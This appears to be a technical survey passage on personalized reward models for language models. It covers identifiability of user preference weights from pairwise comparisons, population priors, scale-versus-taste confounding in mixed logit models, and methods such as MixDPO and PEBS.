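PReF and UserAlign use no population prior when they choose questions for a new user. PReF has already estimated the training users' weights, so it could calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, shrink new users' weights toward $\mu$ instead of zero, and replace $\beta I$ with $\Sigma^{-1}$. Its questions would then concentrate on features people disagree about. If weights on sources have a variance of 1 and weights on length a variance of 0.25, a one-unit difference in sources would start with four times the score of a one-unit difference in length, whereas the two currently start with equal scores.

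CAPE does use population data to choose questions, as do two systems from October 2026. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests one of them, CODuel, on simulated students who each ask 24 questions. For every question, CODuel picks two of six teaching styles and the student chooses between the resulting answers. CODuel learns a mixture prior from earlier students and uses it as the starting point for each new student. The performance measure is how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's best option, so every poor answer shown counts against the system. CODuel's avoidable shortfall was 44 to 48 percent lower than that of randomly chosen pairs. This figure combines the benefits of the prior, the student's own choices and the selection rule, because random pairs use none of them.

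Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested their method, *VISTA*, on real people's recorded answers to the World Values Survey. VISTA asks the question whose answer should reveal most about a set of target questions, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction of what the first was expected to reveal. It stopped after 6 percent of the questionnaire and kept 94 percent of the accuracy gain from using all of a person's answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42 percent. The survey concerns values such as religion and trust, so it is uncertain whether preferences between chatbot responses would be as easy to predict from a few answers.

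None of these results isolates the effect of using an informative prior to select questions. A study could isolate it by comparing two groups with the same estimation method and the same prior in the final fit, using the prior to select questions for only one group. Toubia and colleagues came close to this comparison when they added an informative prior to polyhedral questions in their conjoint simulations.

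UserAlign could also borrow their remedy for mistaken answers, which is to make the weights that an answer contradicts less probable instead of discarding them. The simplest unused tool is aggregate customization, whose fixed questions often did nearly as well as adaptive ones in conjoint studies. With it, a chatbot developer could write and check a dozen short pairs in advance. The tests of PReF, UserAlign and CAPE compare adaptive questions with random ones, but not with a well-designed fixed set.

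## What comparisons can and cannot identify

Better questions make learning faster, but some things remain unknown no matter how many comparisons people answer. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely. Whether comparisons can identify the target depends on whether it is one user's weights, the distribution of weights across a population, or the reward features that all users share.

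### One user's weights

Suppose Ana answers so many comparisons that we know the probability $p$ with which she picks the first response in each pair. Reversing the logit formula gives

$$\beta\cdot d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ holds her weights and $d$ is the difference in features between the two responses. Each comparison is then one linear equation in her weights. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that the equations have a single solution if the matrix with these differences as its rows has full rank, which means that the differences cover every direction in the space of features.

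Covering $K$ directions takes at least $K$ comparisons. A choice question with $J$ responses supplies up to $J-1$ independent differences between responses. FaRM, the reward model of Thonet and colleagues, has 20 weights. Eight questions with three responses each would supply at most 16 independent differences, so at least four combinations of weights would remain unknown however many times the user answered them.

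A Bayesian estimate stays at the prior by default in any direction that the questions never vary. If both responses in every pair are equally humorous, Ana's answers give no direct information about humor. Her estimated weight on it stays at the population mean unless the prior links humor to another feature, as it linked warmth to sources for Ben, and that link comes from other people's answers.

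Comparisons also cannot identify the overall level of the reward, because adding ten to the reward of every response changes no choice. *ResponseRank* (2025), which estimates how strong each preference is, says that we can meaningfully compare only items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If users compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, their answers cannot show whether a poem should score higher than a program, however many answers we collect.

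### Features that move together

Longer responses tend to contain more detail. Suppose Ana's weight on length is −0.5 per hundred words and her weight on detail is 0.8 per level. In every pair she sees, the response that is 100 words longer is also one level more detailed. Her answers then depend only on the sum of the two weights, 0.3, so weights of 0 and 0.3, or of −5 and 5.3, would fit them equally well.

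The prior determines how the sum is split. If both prior means are zero and the prior variances are 0.25 for length and 1 for detail, the estimate divides 0.3 in proportion to the variances, giving 0.06 for length and 0.24 for detail. The table shows how often Ana picks the first response and how often a model fitted to unlimited answers predicts she will.

| First response, compared with the second | Ana | Model |
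|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer and one level more detailed | 57% | 57% |
| Same length, one level more detailed | 69% | 56% |
| 100 words longer, no more detailed | 38% | 51% |

The reward model predicts well as long as length and detail stay correlated. But if a developer tunes a language model to score well on this reward, padding will raise the score slightly even though Ana dislikes padding. This happens because the estimated weight on length is positive.

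A factorial design breaks the link by including every combination of the features' levels. With two levels per feature, there are four responses: short and sparse, short and detailed, long and sparse, and long and detailed. If Ana compares the long, sparse response with the short, detailed one, the log-odds of her choosing the first are $-0.5-0.8=-1.3$, which is the length weight minus the detail weight. We already know that the two weights add up to 0.3, so they must be −0.5 for length and 0.8 for detail.

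Pairs of responses sampled from a language model rarely include a long response with little detail. When two features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, their weights are identifiable in principle, but learning them takes many comparisons. If the differences in length and detail have a correlation of $\rho$ across pairs, and the choices are about equally balanced, the comparisons provide only $1-\rho^2$ as much information about either weight as they would without the correlation. A user would have to answer about five times as many comparisons for the same precision at $\rho=0.9$, and about fifty times as many at $\rho=0.99$. With only twenty answers, the two weights would be little easier to separate at $\rho=0.99$ than if the correlation were perfect.

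If a language model produces the missing combination by padding a response with repetition, a user who rejects that response may dislike the repetition rather than the length.

### One anonymous answer per person

Now suppose that the developer wants the distribution of weights across a population, and that each person answers only one comparison. The data then contain only the share of people who pick the first response for each difference $d$:

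$$S(d)=\int\sigma(\beta\cdot d)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

where $f$ is the density of weights across people. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these shares cannot identify $f$. Let half the population have weights $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. Because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$,

$$S(d)=\tfrac12\sigma(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-\beta\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

for every $d$ and every $\beta$. If half the users share Ana's weights and half have the opposite ones, 62 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second choose the short, warm answer about ibuprofen, and the overall share is 50 percent. Every other question also splits evenly. A population with much stronger opposed tastes would produce the same data, and so would one in which nobody cares about anything.

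The problem goes beyond evenly divided populations. Split $f$ into a part that is the same for $\beta$ and $-\beta$ and a part that changes sign:

$$f(\beta)=\frac{f(\beta)+f(-\beta)}2+\frac{f(\beta)-f(-\beta)}2$$

By the calculation above, the first part contributes exactly one half to every share, whatever its shape. This leaves

$$S(d)=\frac12+\frac12\int\sigma(\beta\cdot d)\,\big[f(\beta)-f(-\beta)\big]\,d\beta$$

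Choice shares therefore depend only on $f(\beta)-f(-\beta)$, the surplus of people with given weights over people with the opposite weights. Suppose 60 percent of users share Ana's weights and 40 percent have the opposite weights, so the surplus is 20 percent. The surplus is also 20 percent in a population where 20 percent share her weights and 80 percent have no preferences, so we cannot distinguish the two populations using anonymous comparisons.

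*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) derives the same limit without assuming logit errors, and describes a condition that removes it. If everyone's weight on some feature has the same sign, as with price, then $\beta$ and $-\beta$ cannot both occur, so the surplus equals $f(\beta)$ wherever it is positive. The proof also requires features that vary without bound, which rules out yes-or-no features.

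A feature that everyone dislikes can still reveal that users disagree about another feature. Suppose everyone gives a factual error a weight of −2, while half give sources a weight of 1.5 and the other half give them −1.5. A response with sources and an error then beats one with neither in 20 percent of choices. If nobody cared about sources, it would win only 12 percent. A chatbot developer would need a feature that everyone dislikes, and factual errors are a better candidate than length, because some users want longer responses.

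Assuming a fixed number of types can also help. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous comparisons of at least five items almost always identify a population with exactly two types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. Five items form ten pairs, which gives ten equations for nine unknowns: four relative scores per type and the proportion of each type. The exceptions form a set with zero volume, so the model is generically but not strictly identifiable, in the terms used in the review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026). An even mix of $\beta$ and $-\beta$ is one exception. The result also assumes that the developer knows there are two types, which real populations may not have.

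### Why a third option helps

Asking each person to choose among three options removes the problem, under conditions that Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, established for conjoint-style data. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, choice shares determine $f$ uniquely if:

- each question has at least three options;
- the features of every option vary over an open region that includes zero;
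- people's weights are independent of the features of the options they see;
- the moments $m_l$, meaning the averages of $\lVert\beta\rVert^l$ across people, are finite and satisfy $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$. This is the Carleman condition, and normal distributions meet it.

A short expansion shows why the number of options matters. Let one of $J$ options have utility $V$ and the others zero. For small $V$, the probability of choosing it is

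$$P\approx\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J^2}\,V+\frac{(J-1)(J-2)}{2J^3}\,V^2$$

Across people, the average of $V$ depends on their average weights, and the average of $V^2$ depends on how widely the weights spread. With two options, the last term is zero, so the spread has no effect; with three, the term is $V^2/27$. Later terms involve higher moments in the same way, and the Carleman condition ensures that only one distribution has the full set of moments.

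Suppose users choose among responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, and half of them put a weight of 2 per hundred words on length while the other half put −2. The responses would get 44, 12 and 44 percent of the choices, compared with a third each if nobody cared about length. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the middle response would still get 31 percent. Telling this apart from a third with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 people, compared with about 30 for the stronger tastes. Inferring opposite tastes from the shares also depends on utility being a weighted sum, because a single group that dislikes medium length would produce the same shares.

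Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". Their algorithm then inferred the types and trained a language model for each. The table gives the percentage of preferences predicted correctly.

| Personality | Two options | Three options | Types known in advance |
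|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.5 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| Opposite of the first | 55.0 | 58.4 | 77.3 |
| Third | 65.1 | 63.4 | 71.0 |

Offering three options raised accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what the models reached when the types were known. Some of the gain may come from the extra information that any three-way choice provides. The theorem's conditions fit text only loosely, because a feature such as whether a response cites sources is either present or absent and cannot vary by small amounts around zero.

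### What pooled answers show about the average

With two options the expansion becomes $\frac12+\frac V4$, so if preferences are weighted sums, pairs of nearly identical responses identify the average weights in a population, even from anonymous answers. Each such pair carries very little information, as the ten-word example showed. With larger differences the logistic curve flattens, so people with strong preferences count for less than the strength of their preferences would imply.

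Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with three equally common types of user.

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others in 50.3 percent of comparisons, so a model trained on the pooled answers ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues prove that when each type's rewards can take any form, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. A developer who takes the mean of a population prior from a pooled reward model builds this distortion into the prior.

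### Several answers from the same person

These negative results concern answers that nobody can link to a person. Once the same person answers two comparisons, with differences $d$ and $d'$, the data also show how often people pick the first response in both:

$$\int\sigma(\beta\cdot d)\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d')\,f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

For small differences, the covariance between the two answers is about $d^\top\Sigma d'/16$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of weights across people. With enough people and enough variety in the questions, we can therefore identify the spread in weights from two linked answers per person, though not from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for the variance of a difference in reward, without assuming that rewards are weighted sums.

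The impossibility result therefore does not apply to hierarchical Bayes, which uses several answers from each respondent. It also cannot explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights on PRISM and Community Alignment, since both datasets record who answered and have many answers per person. It does apply when developers discard user identifiers before training.

How many answers each person has to give depends on how that person's answers to different questions are related. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study the ranking of language models by average utility when a user's taste on one task is unrelated to that user's taste on another. Each user then has to judge the same two models on the same task repeatedly. If the smallest gap in average utility is $\Delta$, the best methods require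 on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats per user and task. Averaging the individual maximum likelihood estimates requires at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$, because random errors push estimates outside the permitted range, and clipping them to that range biases the average. A public leaderboard they discuss had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. With reward features, each person can give fewer answers, because answers to different questions all help estimate the same few weights.

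### Two camps or coin-flippers

When half the users pick one response and half the other, a developer has to decide whether to personalize. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which data can settle this for a single question. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person picks the first response and −1 if they pick the second. Each person has a stable tendency $m$, the average of their answers if they could answer afresh many times. The analysis uses the following quantities:

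- $\mu$ is the average of $m$ across people;
- $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ across people, which measures stable disagreement;
- $\alpha$ is the share of occasions on which a person has no preference, so that a forced choice makes them pick at random.

With one forced answer per person, we can identify only $\mu$, because the share who pick the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$. If 70 percent pick it, $\mu$ is 0.4, but $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to $0.84-\alpha$.

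Repeating the question to the same person identifies $\tau$. For a given person, two independent answers each average $m$, so their product averages $m^2$. Averaging over people gives

$$\tau=E[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}]-\mu^2$$

Equivalently, $\tau/2$ is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person gives two different answers to the same comparison. To learn $\alpha$, which repeated comparisons do not reveal, the developer has to let people abstain and count how many do.

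The following populations all split evenly on the original question.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps with fixed tastes | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin-flippers with a new preference each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| People with no preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Personalization can help only the camps. A developer can treat disagreement among the coin-flippers as noise, and for people with no preference it may be better to ask something else. People in real camps would be less consistent. If each person follows their camp's taste nine times in ten, $m$ is 0.8 or −0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.64. The same person asked twice then gives different answers 18 percent of the time, still far below the 50 percent rate at which two different people disagree.

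Repeating a comparison works only if people answer it the second time without relying on their first answer. If everyone answers at random but 30 percent remember their first answer and repeat it, $\tau$ appears to be 0.3 when it is really zero. Spacing the repeats out would help, as long as tastes do not change in the meantime. A stable difference between people may also reflect something other than taste, such as different interpretations of the instructions.

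Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on data simulated from their own model. They used 512 ordinary answers per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with abstention allowed. Only repeats and abstention together reliably separated the three situations. The estimates are rough at that size, since the standard error of $\tau$ is close to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ repeated pairs. Measuring $\tau$ to within 0.1 takes about 400 repeated pairs. Before building a personal reward model, a developer could spread those repeats over many questions to check whether stable disagreement is common in a dataset.

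Response times can also distinguish the camps from the coin-flippers, even with one anonymous answer per person. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up randomly until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. The evidence drifts toward the preferred option at a rate $v$ equal to the difference in utility. If the boundaries are at $b$ and $-b$, their formulas give an average decision time of $b\tanh(bv)/v$, or $b^2$ when $v=0$. People who pick their favorite nine times in ten would, on average, take about 73 percent as long as coin-flippers.

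Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together identify the average preference. Their estimator removed the bias of choice-only estimates in a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. But the method assumes everyone has the same boundary. People comparing chatbot responses also spend most of their time reading, so differences in reading speed could obscure differences in decision time.

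### Abstaining and "none of these"

Orme's car survey included an option to buy none of the cars. Like abstention, this option keeps a forced choice from being mistaken for a real preference. But shoppers pick "none" because they would rather buy nothing than any of the cars, whereas someone who abstains may find two responses equally good, equally bad or impossible to compare. If a chatbot developer offers "neither is good" as the only alternative to choosing, a user who likes both responses equally is still forced to pick one.

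Unlike abstention, the "none" option also gives the reward a fixed point. Comparisons reveal only differences, so a developer cannot tell whether a user's preferred response was excellent or merely less bad. If "none" has a utility of zero, how often people choose it shows how far the profiles are above or below that level. Adding "none" to a comparison of two profiles turns it into a choice among three options, but the theorem of Fox and colleagues does not automatically cover this case, because people may differ in how willing they are to choose "none", and the researcher cannot vary that feature.

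*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the idea of a fixed point to language models. Its reward model gives each response a normal distribution of utility with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, which comparisons alone cannot identify. The method therefore adds labels that record whether a response exceeds each of two quality thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of labels that say it does, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

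$$\Phi^{-1}(q_1)=\frac{r-t_1}{s},\qquad \Phi^{-1}(q_2)=\frac{r-t_2}{s}$$

These are two equations for two unknowns. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that 84 percent call acceptable and 50 percent call good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If 98 percent called it acceptable and 50 percent called it good, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 0.5. A "none" option provides only one threshold, which is not enough to separate $r$ from $s$.

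### Learned features have no fixed axes

In LoRe and similar methods, the developer learns the features from the same comparisons as the weights. Let $r=w\cdot R(x,y)$ be a user's reward, with $R$ the vector of features. For any invertible matrix $M$, replace $R$ with $M^\top R$ and every user's $w$ with $M^{-1}w$. Then

$$(M^{-1}w)\cdot(M^\top R)=w^\top (M^{-1})^\top M^\top R=w\cdot R$$

Every reward stays the same, so no amount of data from any number of users can distinguish the two versions. Comparisons can identify the set of rewards that the features can express, but not the individual features.

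Suppose one version has features for length and sources, and another has length and the sum of length and sources.

| User | Length | Sources | Length, second version | Length plus sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 |

Both versions make the same predictions, and the length feature is the same in both. But Ana and Ben have equal weights on length in the first version and different weights in the second. A developer who looked at the second version might conclude that Ben dislikes length more than Ana does.

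The choice of version also changes what a simple prior implies. Suppose the prior treats the two weights as independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. In the first version, liking sources implies nothing about liking length. In the second, the total effect of length on the reward is the sum of both weights, so the same prior implies a correlation of 0.71 between liking sources and liking length. Suppose Ben compares only responses of equal length, and his answers lead to an estimate of 1.2 for sources. The first version predicts that he is indifferent to length, while the second predicts that he will choose a response that is 100 words longer 77 percent of the time. He would actually choose it 38 percent of the time.

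An L2 penalty on user weights, like PReF's, has this weakness, but a normal prior with a full covariance matrix avoids it if the developer estimates the prior from training users. If $w$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $M^{-1}w$ has mean $M^{-1}\mu$ and covariance $M^{-1}\Sigma(M^{-1})^\top$, and the predictions stay the same. Hierarchical Bayes has the same advantage, except for the influence of its third-level settings. A developer who prefers a simple penalty can first choose $M$ so that the training users' weights are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and then shrink new users' weights toward the training mean. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by penalizing the products of features and weights, which $M$ leaves unchanged.

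They describe the ambiguity as a consequence of dropping LoRe's rule that weights be nonnegative and sum to one. But LoRe's features have no unique meaning either, because the rule only narrows the ambiguity. If we replace two features $R_1$ and $R_2$ with $1.2R_1-0.2R_2$ and $1.2R_2-0.2R_1$, a user who had all their weight on $R_1$ now has weights of 6/7 and 1/7, which still satisfy the rule and give the same reward.

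Interpretations of a learned model should rest on quantities that do not depend on which version of the model was learned, such as a user's whole reward or the difference between two users' rewards. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, interpret the direction $V\bar w$ that all users share instead of the columns of $V$. A developer who needs separate axes could look for the combination of features on which training users' rewards differ most, measured on a fixed set of responses. FaRM does not have this ambiguity, because GPT-4o names the features before anyone fits the weights.

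## Response noise and differences in scale between people

Comparisons can identify Ana's weights only because the logit model fixes the size of her response error in advance. If some people answer more erratically than others, each person's estimated weights reflect both how much they care about each feature and how consistently they choose.

### Strong tastes or steady answers

Let a person's response error be $1/\lambda$ times the standard size, so that a larger $\lambda$ means steadier answers:

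$$U_j=\beta\cdot x_j+\frac{\varepsilon_j}{\lambda}$$

Multiplying every utility by $\lambda$ doesn't change which one is highest. It gives $\lambda\beta\cdot x_j+\varepsilon_j$, an ordinary logit model with weights $\lambda\beta$, so

$$P(A)=\sigma(\lambda\beta\cdot d)$$

The choices determine the product $\lambda\beta$ but not $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. Suppose Ana's weights on length, warmth and sources are −0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with $\lambda=1$. Someone who cares twice as much about everything but makes errors twice as large has weights of −1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda=0.5$. Both people have the same $\lambda\beta$, so they choose with the same probabilities on every question. Repeating questions would not distinguish them either, because both would change their answers equally often.

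For Cleo, the product is −1, 2 and 3, double Ana's. As in the earlier example of doubled weights, she picks the short, warm answer about ibuprofen 73 percent of the time instead of 62. Her scale is twice Ana's, which may be because she cares more or because she answers more carefully.

The two users still make the same trade-offs, because dividing one weight by another cancels $\lambda$. Both would accept 300 extra words to get sources. Researchers can therefore compare ratios of weights between people without knowing anyone's scale, but the estimated ratios can be rough when the denominator is small. If Ana's weight on length is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, one standard error either way puts the value of sources between 200 and 600 words.

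Learned features have no fixed axes, so the ratio of two reward differences is a safer quantity. For example, one could divide the strength of Ana's preference between two responses by the strength of her preference between another two. This ratio does not depend on $\lambda$ or on the choice of axes.

### Comparing groups

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere addressed the problem for groups in 1993. If an analyst fits separate models to a group of people like Ana and a group like Cleo, all three weights differ, and an ordinary statistical test would lead the analyst to conclude that the groups have different tastes. Their test instead fits one set of weights to both groups and multiplies those weights by an unknown constant in the second group. With $K$ features, this model has $K+1$ unknowns, while separate models have $2K$. If the separate models fit hardly any better, the groups may well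 share the same trade-offs. A second test then checks whether the constant differs from 1.

Reward modelers need the same precaution when they compare countries or age groups. Smaller weights in one country could mean only that annotators there answered less carefully.

### Can a model separate scale from taste?

Louviere and others went on to argue that much of the apparent variation in individual tastes is really variation in scale. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model with both kinds of variation. Person $i$'s weights are

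$$\beta_i=\lambda_i\bar\beta+\gamma\eta_i+(1-\gamma)\lambda_i\eta_i$$

where $\bar\beta$ holds the average weights, $\eta_i$ is the person's own deviation in taste, and $\lambda_i$ is a positive random number with mean 1. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far scale also stretches the deviations.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted this model to ten choice surveys on subjects such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery, along with a version with only scale differences and the usual model with normally distributed weights. By two criteria that penalize extra parameters, one of the two models with scale differences did best on every dataset. These models better represented people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people who choose nearly at random. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledged that choice data cannot distinguish a person with a small error from one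 whose weights are all proportionately larger.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, showed why it is a mistake to read such results as separate measurements of scale and taste, as other researchers have done. They used a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihood of several models. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

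| Distribution of the weights | Without a scale term | With a scale term |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

In the first row, the scale term improves the fit by over 300 points. This improvement could come from differences in scale between people or from a change in the shape of the distribution, because multiplying a normal weight by a random scale also changes its shape. In the third row, the weights stay lognormal when the scale term is added, because the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, and the scale term barely improves the fit.

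Algebra explains the result. Let the logarithms of the time and cost weights have variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and let the logarithm of scale have variance $s$. The data reveal only the variances and covariance of the products, which are

$$a+s,\qquad b+s,\qquad c+s$$

These three equations have four unknowns. A researcher who assumes that $c=0$ attributes all the correlation to scale, and one who assumes that $s=0$ attributes it all to taste. In the Danish data, the two assumptions fit almost equally well (−9,326.5 and −9,326.7).

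Hess and Rose suggest using other information, such as the respondent's measured characteristics or a separate indicator of their engagement. Each option requires its own assumption. Using an engagement score, for example, assumes that engagement affects the respondent's consistency but not their tastes.

Hess and Train (2017) point out in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that a model with a full covariance matrix already allows for scale differences, although it doesn't isolate them. If everyone had Ana's trade-offs and differed only in scale, people with larger weights on sources would also have larger weights on warmth and more negative ones on length. In practice, this pattern is mixed with correlations in taste. A full matrix for eight features has 28 correlations, but the usual version of the model by Fiebig and colleagues has a single parameter for all of them, so that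 parameter reflects both scale differences and correlations in taste.

This is another reason to use hierarchical Bayes in reward modeling. Its covariance matrix can represent the correlations between weights that arise when users differ in scale, which a prior that treats the weights as independent cannot do. LoRe cannot double Ana's weights to represent Cleo, because each user's weights must sum to one. It would need another feature, such as one that is zero for every response, so that Ana could put half her weight on it and Cleo none.

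### Random scale in preference training

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring random scale into direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as its reward. If $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$ with the same $\lambda$ for every comparison. MixDPO averages over a distribution of $\lambda$ and learns the distribution during training:

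$$-\log\int\sigma(\lambda\Delta)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Letting $\lambda$ vary mainly makes surprising answers count for less. Suppose the model's rewards favor the rejected response by 4. With $\lambda=1$, the recorded choice has a probability of 0.018 and adds 4.0 to the loss. If $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the probability is 0.155 and the loss is 1.9, because the answer may have come from someone choosing almost at random.

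This is the mixed logit model from econometrics, except that MixDPO averages over $\lambda$ separately for each comparison, whereas econometricians draw one set of weights per person and apply it to all of that person's answers. MixDPO never uses the record of who answered, so it cannot learn that Cleo is steadier than Ana.

Imai and colleagues tested two shapes for the distribution, lognormal and gamma, on two small language models. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives win rates in percent.

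| Dataset | Language model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

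The lognormal version scored higher than DPO in all six tests, but the difference was significant only in the first. The gamma version gained 11 points in that test but lost 11 and 17 points on the Anthropic data. Imai and colleagues argue that MixDPO behaves like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform, and they consider preferences in the Anthropic data uniform. That would explain a tie with DPO but not such large losses.

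They also propose the variance of $\lambda$ as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. The confounding affects this measure too, because doubling all the rewards and halving every $\lambda$ leaves the loss unchanged but cuts the variance to a quarter. The standard deviation of $\lambda$ divided by its mean would not change, so it would be better for comparing datasets.

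Because $\lambda$ is always positive, MixDPO lets people differ in how strongly they prefer the better response but not in which response they consider better. Imai and colleagues describe this restriction as deliberate. The model would fit a population split into two groups with opposite preferences as if its members had no preference.

### Estimating an annotator's rationality

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take the route of explaining scale by measured characteristics. Everyone shares the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ holds the features of a response, and an annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age or education, has the scale

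$$\lambda(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma\cdot\psi(x)$$

They call this function the annotator's rationality. The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known in advance, and the method estimates $\gamma$ along with $\theta$. For identifiability, they require that $\psi_0$ not be zero everywhere, because otherwise doubling $\gamma$ and halving $\theta$ would leave every choice probability unchanged.

In the simplest case, $\psi_0=1$ and $\psi$ is 1 for experts and 0 for everyone else. Non-experts then have a scale of 1 by definition, and experts have a scale of $1+\gamma$. If the experts' weights are all twice as large as the non-experts', $\gamma$ is 1. But a nonzero $\psi_0$ does not always fix the scale. If $\psi$ had one indicator for experts and another for non-experts, the two would add up to $\psi_0$, so their coefficients could offset any change in it and the scale would again be arbitrary. The paper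 later excludes this case by assuming that the information matrix is invertible.

The condition on $\psi_0$ only fixes the units. The assumption that all annotators share one reward, as in Swait and Louviere's model of two groups, is what separates scale from taste. If experts care more about sources and less about warmth, part of that difference will appear in the estimates as a difference in rationality. The estimated scale can also be negative, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or adversarial behavior. However, a group whose tastes were the opposite of the majority's would also get a negative scale, no matter how carefully its members answered.

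Fitting $\theta$ with $\gamma$ held fixed is a convex problem, as is fitting $\gamma$ with $\theta$ held fixed, so the method alternates small improvements to each. It also produces confidence intervals for rewards, which in simulations contained the true parameter values about 95 percent of the time, as intended. The intervals are at least as wide when rationality is unknown as when it is known. A developer choosing among candidate responses can pick the one with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate, which guards against responses that score well only because of estimation error.

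### Correcting each rater's scores

Ratings contain information about scale that comparisons lack. Suppose one rater's scores rise by 10 points per unit of reward and scatter around that line by 20 points, while another's rise by 5 and scatter by 10. If both choose whichever response they would rate higher, their comparisons look the same, and only their ratings show the difference. But we cannot tell from the ratings whether the first rater has stronger opinions or just uses more of the slider.

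PEBS, Raj's method of converting a shared reward model's scores into each person's ratings, fits a line with slope $a_j$ and offset $b_j$ for each rater $j$:

$$s_{ji}=a_j\,r_{ji}+b_j+\varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $r_{ji}$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is the scatter around the line. PEBS works in three steps:

1. It fits a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares. The slope's error variance is $V_j=\sigma^2/(n_j\,\text{Var}_j(r))$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scatter, $n_j$ the number of ratings, and $\text{Var}_j(r)$ the variance of the reward scores among the responses that rater saw.
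2. It estimates how much true slopes vary between raters, $\tau^2$, by subtracting the average $V_j$ from the variance of the fitted slopes. If the result is negative, it uses zero.
3. It pulls each slope toward the population mean with the usual shrinkage fraction, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V_j)$, and does the same for the offsets.

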